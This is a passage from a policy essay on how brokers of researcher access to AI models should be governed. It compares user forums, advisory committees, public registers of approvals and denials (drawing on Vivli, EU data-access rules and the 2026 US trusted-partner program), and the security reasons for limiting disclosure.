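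The House Science Committee adopted the substitute by voice vote, with one amendment to make resources interoperable, and sent the bill to the full House by 29 votes to none. The committee describes the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes". That description understates the changes, because the substitute removed three governing or advisory structures. Nothing in the committee's account of the meeting suggests that anyone tried to restore them.

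The vote took place on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*. None of the AI bills the committee approved last summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte said then that he might combine them into one package for a December vote. In late November he still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress opens on January 3, 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, though the article does not mention the CREATE AI Act by name. Bills that Congress has not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to start again.

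Even with the committees removed from the bill, NSF can require an operator to consult users as a condition of its funding, and a short statute is easier to adapt. But a funding agreement lasts only a few years and the agency can rewrite it, so a requirement in law would give users more security.

### The operations center's User Forum

NSF has made a user forum a condition of funding. In September 2025 it invited bids for an operations center, offering up to $35 million over as many as five years. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) requires the winner to convene a User Forum of NAIRR users. The center designs the forum's initial governance but must then let it elect a chair and board from among the users and operate independently. The forum is meant to share good practice and give the center feedback on efficiency and users' needs.

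The forum is better than the task force's plan in one respect, since users rather than the operator would choose their representatives, but it is weaker in others. The task force wanted written guidance every year, which the operator would pass on to federal overseers, and it required the operator to evaluate users' requests. The solicitation's terms for the forum require none of this. NSF says only that it "may" separately set up an advisory board or pay for an evaluation of the whole program. Because the forum consists of users, rejected applicants have no obvious place in it.

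Companies that supply resources have a stronger feedback channel than users do. They already run their own partner forum, which NSF attends, and through it they can give feedback to both the operations center and the federal office that supervises it. Suppliers are worth keeping close because they can stop supplying. But users' formal feedback goes to the center even when the complaint is about the center, while a supplier with the same complaint can take it to the people who control the center's funding.

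When NSF announced the winning team on September 1, 2026, it promised that the center would gather input from the research community but did not mention the User Forum. The omission probably means little, since announcements rarely go into such detail.

The terms are not final either. Three months after the award, the center has to give NSF an updated plan for dealing with users and suppliers. If the award dates from the announcement, that plan is due about now. Within a year the center has to propose how it will take over allocations and user support, and NSF will review its performance after two years. Researchers could ask for a right to data or to written answers at any of these points, and NSF could make the forum's opinion part of the review without waiting for Congress.

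### When managers ignore advice

The obvious objection to advisory committees is that managers can ignore their advice. A director can thank the committee and do nothing. This is hard to detect from outside, because a recommendation the director has dropped looks the same as one still under consideration. The members eventually notice, and the busiest and most capable of them stop coming. The broker can still cite the committee as evidence that it listens.

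NAIRR's history lends the objection some support. The task force was itself an advisory body, with a mandate from Congress, and it worked for eighteen months. It recommended a User Committee, but almost four years later NAIRR instead has a requirement for a forum with fewer duties. Each change may have had good reasons, but none appear in the pilot's governance page or the committee's summary of the substitute.

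Supporters of advisory committees can reply that managers should have a published duty to respond to committee advice. Federal law already imposes a similar duty on the Secretary of Transportation, who receives recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The Secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation. The board cannot force the department to act, but the public can see which recommendations the department refused.

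A broker's charter could adapt this. The committee would vote on formal recommendations, so the director would not have to answer every passing remark. The director would have perhaps 30 days to accept or reject each recommendation, with reasons, and to give a date for anything accepted. The broker would publish each recommendation with its reply, and would send any unanswered recommendation to its board and its funder. Two recommendations a month would require 24 replies a year, a modest amount of work for a director with staff.

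Suppose the committee recommends that the broker offer word probabilities to any applicant who has completed one project without incident. The director might answer that the broker lacks the staff to check past projects, in which case the committee can ask the funder to pay for another position. Or the director might answer that the developer has refused, which would be useful to know because applicants often cannot tell whether the broker or the developer is blocking their request. Developers may dislike being named in such replies, so the broker would have to negotiate the right to name them in its agreements. Some reasons, such as an unrepaired security flaw, would have to stay confidential for a time, and the director could give those to the committee in private.

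Even with a duty to respond, directors can learn to write prompt, courteous replies without substance, and the committee can do little about them except publish its own assessment. The duty also cannot stop the broker from signing a bad agreement, because the committee may not hear of it until after the director has signed. The ALS rule helps because it requires the director to tell users about changes while they are still proposals. A broker should have both rules and give the committee time to comment before narrowing eligibility or giving up an access level.

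A director who has heard the objections and answered them in public can still go ahead. Supporters of an advisory committee accept this so that one person remains responsible. Researchers who expect the broker to side with developers on the most important decisions insist on votes for this reason.

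## The case for publishing approvals, denials, reasons and waiting times

Researchers who have neither votes nor a committee can still hold a broker to account if the broker publishes its decisions. A decision register is a public list of requests with their outcomes and, in fuller versions, the reasons. Its supporters argue that publishing decisions keeps a broker in check with less effort than board seats do, because anyone can check the broker's work without first winning an election.

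A public register of decisions lets rejected applicants compare their requests with similar ones. Suppose a broker refuses a researcher's request to fine-tune a model because it considers the project too risky. If the register shows that the broker approved four similar requests that year, she has grounds for a complaint. If the broker refused all four, she can stop suspecting the reviewers and redesign the project. Staff who expect such comparisons have an incentive to treat similar requests alike and to record reasons they would be willing to defend.

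A register also helps people who tend not to be represented on the board. A student can read two years of refusals before writing a first proposal. Someone with a friend at the broker could always ask what gets refused, so publishing this information removes one advantage of being well connected.

Publishing this information should take only modest extra work, because the broker's staff need most of it anyway to process requests. If filling in the public version takes 15 minutes per decision, a broker that makes 240 decisions a year spends 60 hours on it. Some entries will take longer, since staff will have to remove confidential details.

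### What a register should contain

A list of approved projects is of little use to a rejected applicant. A register for an AI access broker needs at least these fields:

| Field | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Requests begun | How many people tried, including those who gave up on the form |
| Requests withdrawn, and at which stage | Whether applicants drop out before anyone has to refuse them |
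| Requests decided | The number to divide by when judging the reviewers |
| Approved in full, approved in part, denied | How often applicants get what they asked for |
| Access level asked for and given | Whether an approved project got API queries when it needed fine-tuning |
| Reason for each denial or reduction | What the next applicant should change |
| Who denied it | Whether the broker or the developer blocked the request |
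| Days taken at each stage | Where requests wait, and for how long |

The most important field in an AI broker's register may be the one that records who denied a request. If the register lists refusals by the broker and by developers simply as "denied", the broker gets blamed for developers' decisions, and readers can't see whether one developer refuses far more often than the others.

A broker should publish both the median and the longest waiting times. If nine applicants wait 20 days and a tenth waits 200, the mean is 38 days, which no applicant experienced, and the median is 20 days, which does not reflect the tenth applicant's wait. The broker should also count the requests it has not yet decided, because otherwise it can improve its average by leaving hard cases unfinished.

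### One set of requests, three approval rates

Suppose researchers begin 300 requests in a year. They withdraw 60, and the broker decides the other 240. It approves 192 and denies 48. But it gives 70 of the approved projects a lower access level than the applicant asked for, which leaves 122 full approvals.

| What the broker counts | Calculation | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| All approvals, out of requests decided | 192 ÷ 240 | 80% |
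| All approvals, out of requests begun | 192 ÷ 300 | 64% |
| Full approvals, out of requests begun | 122 ÷ 300 | 41% |

All three rates are correct. Reviewers approve 80 percent of the requests that reach them, and a broker will be tempted to use that figure in its annual report. The 64 percent rate is a better guide for someone deciding whether to start the form, and 41 percent is the share of people who got what they wanted.

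The approval rate among decided requests is also the easiest to improve without helping anyone. Suppose the staff call 20 of the 48 applicants they are about to refuse and suggest that they withdraw. The number of decided requests falls to 220 and the approval rate rises to 87 percent, although the same 192 projects get access. The approval rate out of all 300 requests stays the same. A broker should therefore publish the counts so that readers can calculate both rates themselves.

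### Comparing two groups of applicants

A register can also reveal differences between groups of applicants. Suppose that, in the 240 decisions, the broker approved 162 of 180 requests from large universities (90 percent) and 30 of 60 from independent researchers (50 percent).

Luck is an implausible explanation, because if both groups had the same chance of approval, a gap this wide would appear less than once in a million such years. The same gap would be much weaker evidence if there were fewer applicants. If only two independent researchers had applied and the broker had refused one, their approval rate would also be 50 percent. But even if each applicant has a 90 percent chance of approval, there is a 19 percent chance that the broker refuses at least one of the two.

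The gap still does not prove bias, because the two groups may have asked for different things. Here is one way the same totals could arise:

| Access requested | Large universities | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 150 of 150 approved | 10 of 10 approved |
| Deeper access | 12 of 30 approved | 20 of 50 approved |
| Total | 162 of 180 (90%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

In this version the broker approves every request for queries and 40 percent of requests for deeper access, whoever is asking. The whole gap arises because the independents mostly ask for deeper access. To see this, readers need to know the access levels requested as well as the two approval rates.

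Matching rates do not prove fairness either. The independents may have written better proposals for deeper access and deserved a higher rate. Unfairness may also arise before a decision, when requests are withdrawn. If 50 of the 60 withdrawn requests came from independents, then 30 of the 110 requests they began led to access (27 percent), compared with 162 of 190 for the universities (85 percent). Someone has to read the refused files to find out whether reviewers judged the proposals fairly, and a register can only help that person choose which ones to read first.

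### Vivli's list of refusals

The best working example is Vivli, a platform through which drug companies, universities and others share patient-level data from clinical trials. Like an AI access broker, it handles requests for something other organizations own and can refuse to supply. Vivli (2026) reports that researchers had submitted 2,233 requests by October 1, 2026. It counts 1,054 as approved, 281 as denied and 865 as withdrawn by the researcher, with another 228 in progress and 104 awaiting revisions.

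The approval rate depends heavily on which total is used. Vivli approved 47 percent of the requests submitted, but 79 percent of those that ended in an approval or a denial. The five outcomes add up to 2,532, which is 299 more than the number of requests, so Vivli presumably counts some requests under more than one outcome. This makes every rate here approximate and complicates the most striking finding, that researchers withdrew three times as many requests as the data owners denied.

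Denials have grown faster than approvals. In November 2022, Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022) reported about 621 requests, 342 approvals and 62 denials, which made denials 15 percent of approvals and denials combined. If Vivli counted the same way in both years, the share since then is 24 percent. The owners may have become stricter, or the requests weaker. Some requests are certainly thin, and one refused proposal has only a trial's registration number for a title.

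Vivli also publishes a list of refusals, sorted by reason. Each entry gives the company or institution that refused, the number of studies involved, the proposal's title and a request number, but not the researcher's name. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* (April 2026) has 25 entries under the heading for requests that compete with the data owner's publication plans, ten of them from Boehringer Ingelheim. Another 15 entries cite a possible conflict of interest and competitive risk.

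An AI developer could have the same motive. If its own safety team is writing a paper on deception, an outside project on deception is unwelcome competition. Anthropic's published terms would allow the company to reject the project and say nothing. Vivli's list is evidence that suppliers will sometimes tolerate much more openness, since the companies it names keep sharing data through Vivli even though it publishes their self-interested refusals.

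The list also shows changes over time. The February 2025 version, Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* (2025), has seven entries citing legal, contractual or consent restrictions, none of them from Roche. Thirteen months later there were 74, including 39 from Roche. Roche may have changed its policy, discovered a problem with its consent forms, or started filing refusals under a different heading. The list does not show which, but it lets researchers see the increase and ask Roche about it, which they would not know to do from a single refusal letter.

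Some of the most useful entries concern a single proposal that several owners refused. Request 9106 sought to identify groups of patients who had better outcomes in trials, and five owners gave five different reasons for refusing all or part of it:

| Data owner | Studies refused | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GlaxoSmithKline | 71 | The project's aim was commercial or related to litigation |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | 28 | The proposal lacked clear scientific merit |
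| Bayer | 4 | The data did not suit the proposal |
| AstraZeneca | 1 | Legal, contractual or consent restrictions |
| Duke University | 1 | The study had not collected the data |

The last three reasons could all be right, because they concern different trials. But a project's aim and merit do not depend on which company receives it. If GlaxoSmithKline was right that the project was commercial, the others either missed this or did not object. An AI broker that sends one proposal to three developers could get similarly inconsistent answers, and it would take a register to bring them together.

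The 2025 list also includes refusals that would worry anyone who wants outsiders to check a company's work. Pfizer and Regeneron both refused data for a re-analysis of the main studies behind European drug approvals, on the grounds that the proposal lacked clear scientific merit. The Medical Research Council gave the same reason for refusing a project on independent integrity checks of clinical trials. These may have been poor proposals. But data owners have an obvious interest in rejecting projects that might expose problems in their work, and a heading of a few words is too short to rule out that motive.

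### Requests that end without a refusal

Vivli's withdrawals are hard to interpret because it reports them as a single total. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, another platform for trial data, breaks its figures down by stage. Its page of *Metrics* (2024) follows 757 proposals from May 2013 to the spring of 2024, and the numbers at each stage add up:

| Stage | Entered | Refused or told to resubmit | Applicant withdrew, stopped replying or rejected the terms | Still in process | Passed |
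|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements check | 757 | 26 | 134 | 4 | 593 |
| Independent review panel | 593 | 91 | 17 | 1 | 484 |
| Data sharing agreement | 484 | 0 | 64 | 36 | 384 |
| Data preparation | 384 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 374 |

The review panel approved 84 percent of the proposals it decided, but only 49 percent of all proposals got as far as having data ready to use. Applicants dropped 222 proposals, nearly twice as many as the 117 that the platform refused or sent back. They dropped 71 of those 222 after the panel had approved them, mostly while negotiating the legal agreement. The chemist whose AI award stalled in her university's software review would have been one such case. A broker that publishes only its panel's decisions would not show that these 71 approved proposals were dropped.

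Some of these researchers probably lost interest or found other data. The table does not distinguish them from those who gave up because of the paperwork. A broker could learn more by asking everyone who withdraws for a one-line reason.

The same page gives times for the 47 proposals submitted in 2021. The initial administrative checks took two months on average, and the independent panel's scientific review took one. With these figures, applicants can see that the checks caused more of the delay than the reviewers, whom they might reasonably have blamed otherwise. The average time from submission to access was 5.5 months, but that figure is based on only four proposals.

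Early reports on these platforms were much harder to use. Applied Clinical Trials' *Data Sharing One Year Later* (2014) reported that the panel had approved 36 proposals in roughly its first year. That could reflect a lenient panel or a strict one, depending on how many researchers applied. Two years later, a study of three platforms, including this one, gave a fuller picture. Researchers had submitted 234 proposals, of which 177 met the initial requirements. Reviewers rejected only 6.8 percent of the proposals that reached them, but fewer than half of all those submitted, 113, led to a signed agreement, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016). Some of the others may still have been in progress. Only five of the 113 projects set out to validate a trial's main result.

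### Standards for public bodies

Public bodies that control research data have begun to agree on what they should publish. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has many data access committees for genetic data, some serving one institute and others several. NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)* lists decisions by committee. This would be sensible for any broker with more than one panel, because if two panels receive similar requests and one refuses three times as many, the difference is probably due more to the panels than to the applicants.

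In Britain, Health Data Research UK has written standards for organizations that hold health data. *Improving transparency in data access processes* (Macaulay, Bellavia and colleagues, 2025) describes how poor transparency was at the start. Only 22 of 45 organizations replied to a 2021 survey. Of those, 11 had clear criteria that a layperson could follow, and 8 linked to a register of how researchers used their data. A review of 72 organizations' websites the next year found that about 80 percent offered neither a downloadable application form nor a detailed account of how they assessed applications.

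The standards call for organizations to publish summaries of approved projects within three months, the minutes or main decisions of their access committees, and their rejections. Each organization decides how much detail to give. A published rejection need not name the researcher, and the reason can be as general as the sensitivity of the data or the type of organization that applied. The standards also suggest publishing examples of completed application forms, including unsuccessful ones. New applicants would probably learn more from these than from a guidance note.

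Macaulay and her co-authors also provide rare evidence on cost. With support from the Medical Research Council, Health Data Research UK gave 19 organizations grants of £1,000 to about £15,000, roughly £245,000 in total, to adopt some of the standards within five months. Fourteen adopted the standard on data use and decisions, and 13 of those published committee decisions, in some cases including denials. The grants also paid for new websites, animations and focus groups, so a register alone should cost less. But the project ended too soon to show whether the organizations kept their registers up to date, and Macaulay and her colleagues did not measure whether any committee decided differently afterward.

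A data holder can report openly even when it receives few requests, as the Medical Research Council (MRC) did for its own archive. MRC's *Data Access Committee Annual Report of Activity 2021* (2022) records one application, which the committee approved after nine weeks. There were no refusals or appeals, and the committee canceled two meetings because nobody had applied. The 100 percent approval rate is meaningless with only one application. Still, the report is a good template for a new AI broker, which may also have few requests at first. It takes two pages, names the committee's members and includes the zero counts. Readers should watch for gaps in such reports, though. This one lists the times for signing the agreement and transferring the data only as "To be added".

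### The European scheme for platform data

The European Union has built a public broker for data held by large online platforms, and its rules favor publishing approvals over denials. Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators vet researchers who want nonpublic data to study risks to European society. If a regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data. Most of the platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of the decisions.

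The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives the regulator 80 working days to send the request to the platform or explain to the researcher why it will not. The regulator can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date. When it sends a request, it must publish an overview of the research topic, the platform, the data and the conditions of access. If the platform objects and the regulator changes the request, the regulator must update the overview, so a reader who kept the earlier version could see what the regulator had conceded.

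When regulators refuse an application, the regulation requires only a private explanation to the applicant, so a register built on these rules lists only approvals. The media scholar Axel Bruns reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), his notes on a September 2026 conference talk, that regulators had not yet approved any application for nonpublic data, nearly a year after the scheme opened. One stated purpose of the published overviews is to help researchers write relevant applications. Published refusals would help at least as much, especially while there are no approvals to read.

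Official totals have added little. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that 49 applications had been submitted by May 19 and were under assessment. The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that an official had confirmed no researcher had obtained access. Neither account gave the number of refusals, although the Irish regulator had refused at least one application in February. The law firm Matheson, which advises clients on the scheme, knew only of "a report of" one rejection. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* page sets out the criteria and offers a monthly newsletter, but the page itself has no count of decisions.

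The February refusal is public because the applicants published it. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of three, from two Dutch universities, asked for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and received their answer on February 19, close to the 80-day limit. The application had failed five of seven criteria, even though two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

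Their account also shows how detailed a published reason needs to be. They work full time at universities, yet one of the five failures was that they had not proved they were eligible researchers. The problem was that their documents were not in an official language of the authority that made the decision. A register entry of "eligibility not proved" would have misled everyone who read it, whereas "documents not in English or Irish" would have saved the next applicant four months. The regulator's page now warns applicants about the language requirement.

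Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for being rejected, and write that they applied before much of the guidance existed. Few rejected researchers will be so candid in public. If a broker relies on applicants to publish their own refusals, the record will be skewed towards applicants who are confident or angry.

### AI access programs

The European scheme may soon matter to people who study AI. Bruns also notes that the law now covers ChatGPT, which the EU has designated as a very large search engine because the law has no category for AI platforms. Researchers studying risks to society in the EU could therefore ask a regulator for OpenAI's data on ChatGPT. It is harder to say whether the scheme could ever extend to a model's inner workings. Under the present rules, the public would not learn of any refusals.

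Most of the AI programs that Lavinda examined reported neither use nor results. NSF reports how many projects the NAIRR pilot supported, but nobody can calculate an approval rate without the number of requests. Anthropic doesn't notify the applicants it rejects, so they have no decision date with which to measure their wait. A developer that wanted to improve on this could start by publishing four numbers a year, without revealing anything about its models: requests received, requests approved, requests denied, and the median number of days to a decision.

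### Whether publication changes decisions

The argument for registers assumes that a broker will behave better if people can see what it does. The nearest thing to a test is the case of X, the social network. European law has researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, so X both held the data and decided who could have it. It approved barely 5 percent of researchers' requests, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act* (2026). In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, and treated a wait of more than two months as an undue delay.

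Researchers had meanwhile built their own register, a tracker run by the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, to which applicants can send their correspondence with platforms. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, reports that none of the tracked applicants to X had received direct access and that many had gone through rounds of what looked like prewritten questions. The tracker's figure of zero is lower than the Commission's 5 percent, probably because people who got access had less reason to send in their letters. Even so, the tracker correctly showed that X rarely granted access.

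In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which X promised faster vetting, fewer unnecessary questions and free access. X has six months to carry it out and must then undergo an outside audit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. A board of European regulators had found the plan insufficient. It is too early to know whether X now approves more requests.

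This only weakly supports the idea that publication works by itself. The approval rate became widely known only in January, after X had been fined, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released the Commission's decision. The researchers' evidence and advocacy may have helped bring about the case, but X made its promises to a regulator that could fine it again. Researchers who publish an AI developer's refusals would have no such power behind them.

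Vivli's lists also suggest that public embarrassment isn't enough to stop companies from refusing requests to protect their own publication plans. Anyone could read which companies had refused for this reason, yet the number of such entries rose from 19 to 25 between February 2025 and April 2026. Boehringer Ingelheim, which already had the most, added one, and AbbVie added its first three. The number of requests was also growing, and there might have been more refusals without the list.

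A register is therefore more likely to change what applicants do than what a determined supplier does. Applicants can fix a translation, ask for a different access level or avoid a developer that always refuses. The broker's funder could put pressure on the broker as well by attaching consequences to the figures. A grant agreement might require the broker to explain in writing any gap of more than 20 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, or any median wait over 60 days. In the worked example, the broker would have to explain the 40-point gap between universities and independents, and show whether the access levels accounted for it.

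## The case for limiting what a broker discloses

Anyone can read a public register, including the people a broker is supposed to keep out. Supporters of discretion therefore say a broker should publish much less than a full list of requests, outcomes and reasons. Their case is stronger for AI models than for most research data, because nobody can take back a frontier model once a thief has copied it.

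### What a register could give away

Publishing exact criteria helps impostors. Suppose a broker announces that it approves fine-tuning for anyone with a university email address, two papers on AI safety and a letter from a head of department. Someone who wants to strip out a model's safeguards now knows what to borrow, buy or forge. If the broker keeps some of its checks private, the impostor has to guess what else the reviewers will look at.

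Publishing researchers' names could make them targets. A thief can use an entry that lists a name, a model, an access level and an end date to work out whose account is worth stealing and how long it will stay open. A university group is likely to be an easier target than the developer.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of letting outsiders into closed frontier models, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after a project ends. The paper comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, and draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert also warn that access that looks harmless can be a step toward something worse, so a broker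 needs to protect more than its most privileged users.

Google supported the project, and a developer has an interest in how seriously people take these risks. But the experts included independent evaluators, as well as Harrington and Vermeulen, who had criticized developers as gatekeepers. Hurel and colleagues concluded that outside access needs protections fitted to each risk rather than a blanket restriction. They acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents, which makes it hard to say how often incidents occur.

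Publishing denials can harm a researcher's reputation. A public entry that reads "Denied: risk of misuse" looks bad to a hiring committee, even if the reviewers only meant that the security plan was too short. The entry may still turn up in searches years after the broker has approved a revised application. Researchers who fear this may ask for less access than they need, or not apply at all.

The last argument is that developers will not give sensitive models to a broker that leaks, and a broker without models is no use to researchers. In February 2023, as Hurel and colleagues recount, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. Even a register entry for a project on an unreleased model could reveal to competitors that the model exists and roughly when it might come out. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges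 in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a RUSI event in May 2026 wanted outside evaluators to have deeper access than an API provides, but also stressed the risks to trade secrets and security. A developer that grants deeper access has more to lose if the broker is careless.

### The trusted partner program

In 2026 the US government helped choose who received new frontier models, and published very little about how it chose. Developers had previously made these choices alone. Anthropic, for example, had given its Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws, to selected partners so they could fix their systems before others got the model.

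On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary framework for early access to AI models. Developers could give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before "other trusted partners" received them, and could work with the government to select those partners. The stated aims were secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, so the program was not for researchers who study the models. But a company that wanted access and didn't get it was in much the same position as a rejected researcher.

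The selection of customers began before the framework was ready. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that there were about 20 of these customers and that OpenAI had named none of them. The same day, Anthropic said it could restore Mythos 5, which it had taken offline to comply with a government directive, to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Neither announcement included the number of refusals, so outsiders could not calculate an approval rate.

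The criteria were also unclear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. John Coleman, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, asked in The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026), "What factors are they using?"

The administration finished the framework by early August but did not release it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify. The executive order classifies the test for which models count as "covered". This is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact test could tune a model to score just below the threshold.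 But the order does not classify the choice of partners, nor does it require the government to publish anything about that choice.

One official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CNBC's sources disagreed, and OpenAI had already said that its customers needed the administration's approval. OpenAI defended the restriction as a temporary step toward a wider release but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Next Web reported that the administration also said it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on a draft. In these replies, neither the administration nor OpenAI explained why the criteria for partners had to stay secret.

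The secrecy also did not apply to everyone. On August 4 officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also mentions a variety of smaller companies, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that the talks generally excluded smaller and open-source developers. Even the companies that attended may not have learned much. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the reported tests for whether the framework covers a model. Still, companies that attended could ask questions and the rest could not.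 Researchers had a similar complaint in 2024, when they said it helped to know someone at OpenAI.

Secrecy could hurt the program too. People in the industry worried that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the review, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They warned in their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), that a lack of accountability would probably damage public trust. The same month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that outsiders did not understand how the trusted partner program worked, although membership had become one of the "hottest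 tickets" in American business.

The government has since become more open about other parts of its AI policy. It released the accord it signed with developers on September 29, under which they agreed to outside audits of their safety controls, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for those controls, but Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* does not mention trusted partners. Other changes have become public only through the press. In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped a request that developers not share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). As of early December, the administration is not known to have published its criteria for partners, a list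 of partners or a count of refusals.

### Criteria and names

A broker can publish what applicants must show and still protect itself from impostors by not disclosing how it checks. An honest applicant needs to know only that the broker will confirm where they work, not whom it calls or what makes a letter look forged.

Some published detail will still help impostors, so the broker has to weigh that against the honest applicants who fail because the rules are vague. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 10 are impostors:

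| | Impostors who get in | Honest applicants who fail over avoidable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | 2 | 150 |
| Detailed criteria | 5 | 50 |

With these invented numbers, the detailed criteria let in three more impostors and save 100 honest applicants. If each impostor gets $1,000 of API credits, the broker loses $3,000 and should publish the details. If impostors get access to a model's internals, even one more may be too many. A broker could therefore publish detailed criteria for ordinary API access and add unpublished checks for deeper access. Applicants for deeper access should still know that additional checks exist and how long they take.

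The simplest way to reduce the risk of publishing names is to publish them later. A closed account is no longer worth stealing, so the broker could publish each researcher's name and project a month after access ends, once someone has confirmed that the account is closed. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 on June 26 and released it generally on July 9. After the general release, thieves could no longer have used a list of the first 20 customers to find a model that others lacked. They might have used it to decide whom to watch before the next release, if the government tends to choose the same companies. In that case, the government could still have published how many customers asked for access and how many it approved.

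Developers do not always think names need hiding. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced which organizations would receive their deepest outside access, and both lists included METR. METR may have better defenses than a doctoral student, so a broker could name institutions at once and individuals later. It should also let researchers ask for a longer delay.

### Denials and small counts

To protect reputations, a broker can give the full reason for a denial to the applicant alone. The applicant can still publish it, as Goanta and Iamnitchi did with their refusal in Ireland. But others cannot compare decisions explained only in private letters, so the broker should also publish how many requests it denied for each reason, without names or project titles. Vivli leaves out only the names, which may not be enough, because colleagues in a small field may recognize a project by its title.

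Totals can identify people too when the numbers are small. Suppose a broker decides 32 requests for deeper access in six months, and only one comes from an independent researcher. The table shows four ways to publish the denials:

| Applicants | Requests | Exact denials | One count hidden | Two counts hidden | Groups merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large universities | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Small universities | 11 | 5 | 5 | Hidden | 6, including independents |
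| Independent researchers | 1 | 1 | Hidden | Hidden | Included above |
| Total | 32 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

If the independent researcher has told colleagues that she applied, the exact figures reveal that the broker turned her down. Hiding only her count doesn't prevent this, because anyone can subtract 8 and 5 from 14. The broker also has to hide, or "suppress" as statisticians call it, the count for small universities. Readers then know only that the two hidden counts add up to 6. The broker may have denied five small-university applicants and the independent researcher, or six small-university applicants and not her. It must also hide the approvals for both groups, or readers could subtract them from the requests to find the denials.

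Merging the two groups is simpler. Readers see that the broker denied 6 of 12 requests but cannot tell what happened to any one applicant.

A count of two is hardly safer than a count of one. If two independent researchers apply and the broker denies one, an outsider cannot tell which, but the successful applicant knows that the other was denied. A broker might therefore publish only counts of five or more. Even this minimum does not help when the broker denies everyone in a group, because "10 of 10 denied" reveals the outcome for all ten.

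Frequent updates cause a similar leak. If a running total goes from 14 denials on Monday to 15 on Tuesday, anyone who knows whose decision was due on Tuesday can work out the result. Publishing the totals every six months avoids most of this.

With these methods, readers can no longer tell from the merged figures whether the broker treats independent researchers worse than universities. The broker can recover some of that information by waiting until a separate figure for independents covers more requests. If independents make about six requests a year, a two-year figure would cover about twelve. A new broker with ten requests in its first year may be able to publish little more than overall totals and waiting times.

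The trusted partner program had a similar problem. Twenty customers spread over ten industries would average two each, so a breakdown by industry might have identified some of them. That justifies leaving out the breakdown, but not leaving out how many companies asked and how many the government refused.

### Inspection by cleared outsiders

Of the reasons for limiting disclosure, developers' fear of leaks is the hardest to address with partial publication, because some of the evidence behind a decision is secret. A broker may have refused a project because of an unrepaired security flaw or something it knows about an unreleased model. But protecting a model does not require hiding every decision about access to it. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks, and none of them is the publication of an approval or a refusal. It is encouraging that the drug companies tolerate Vivli's list, but this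 is not conclusive, since a stolen frontier model could do more damage than a stolen trial dataset.

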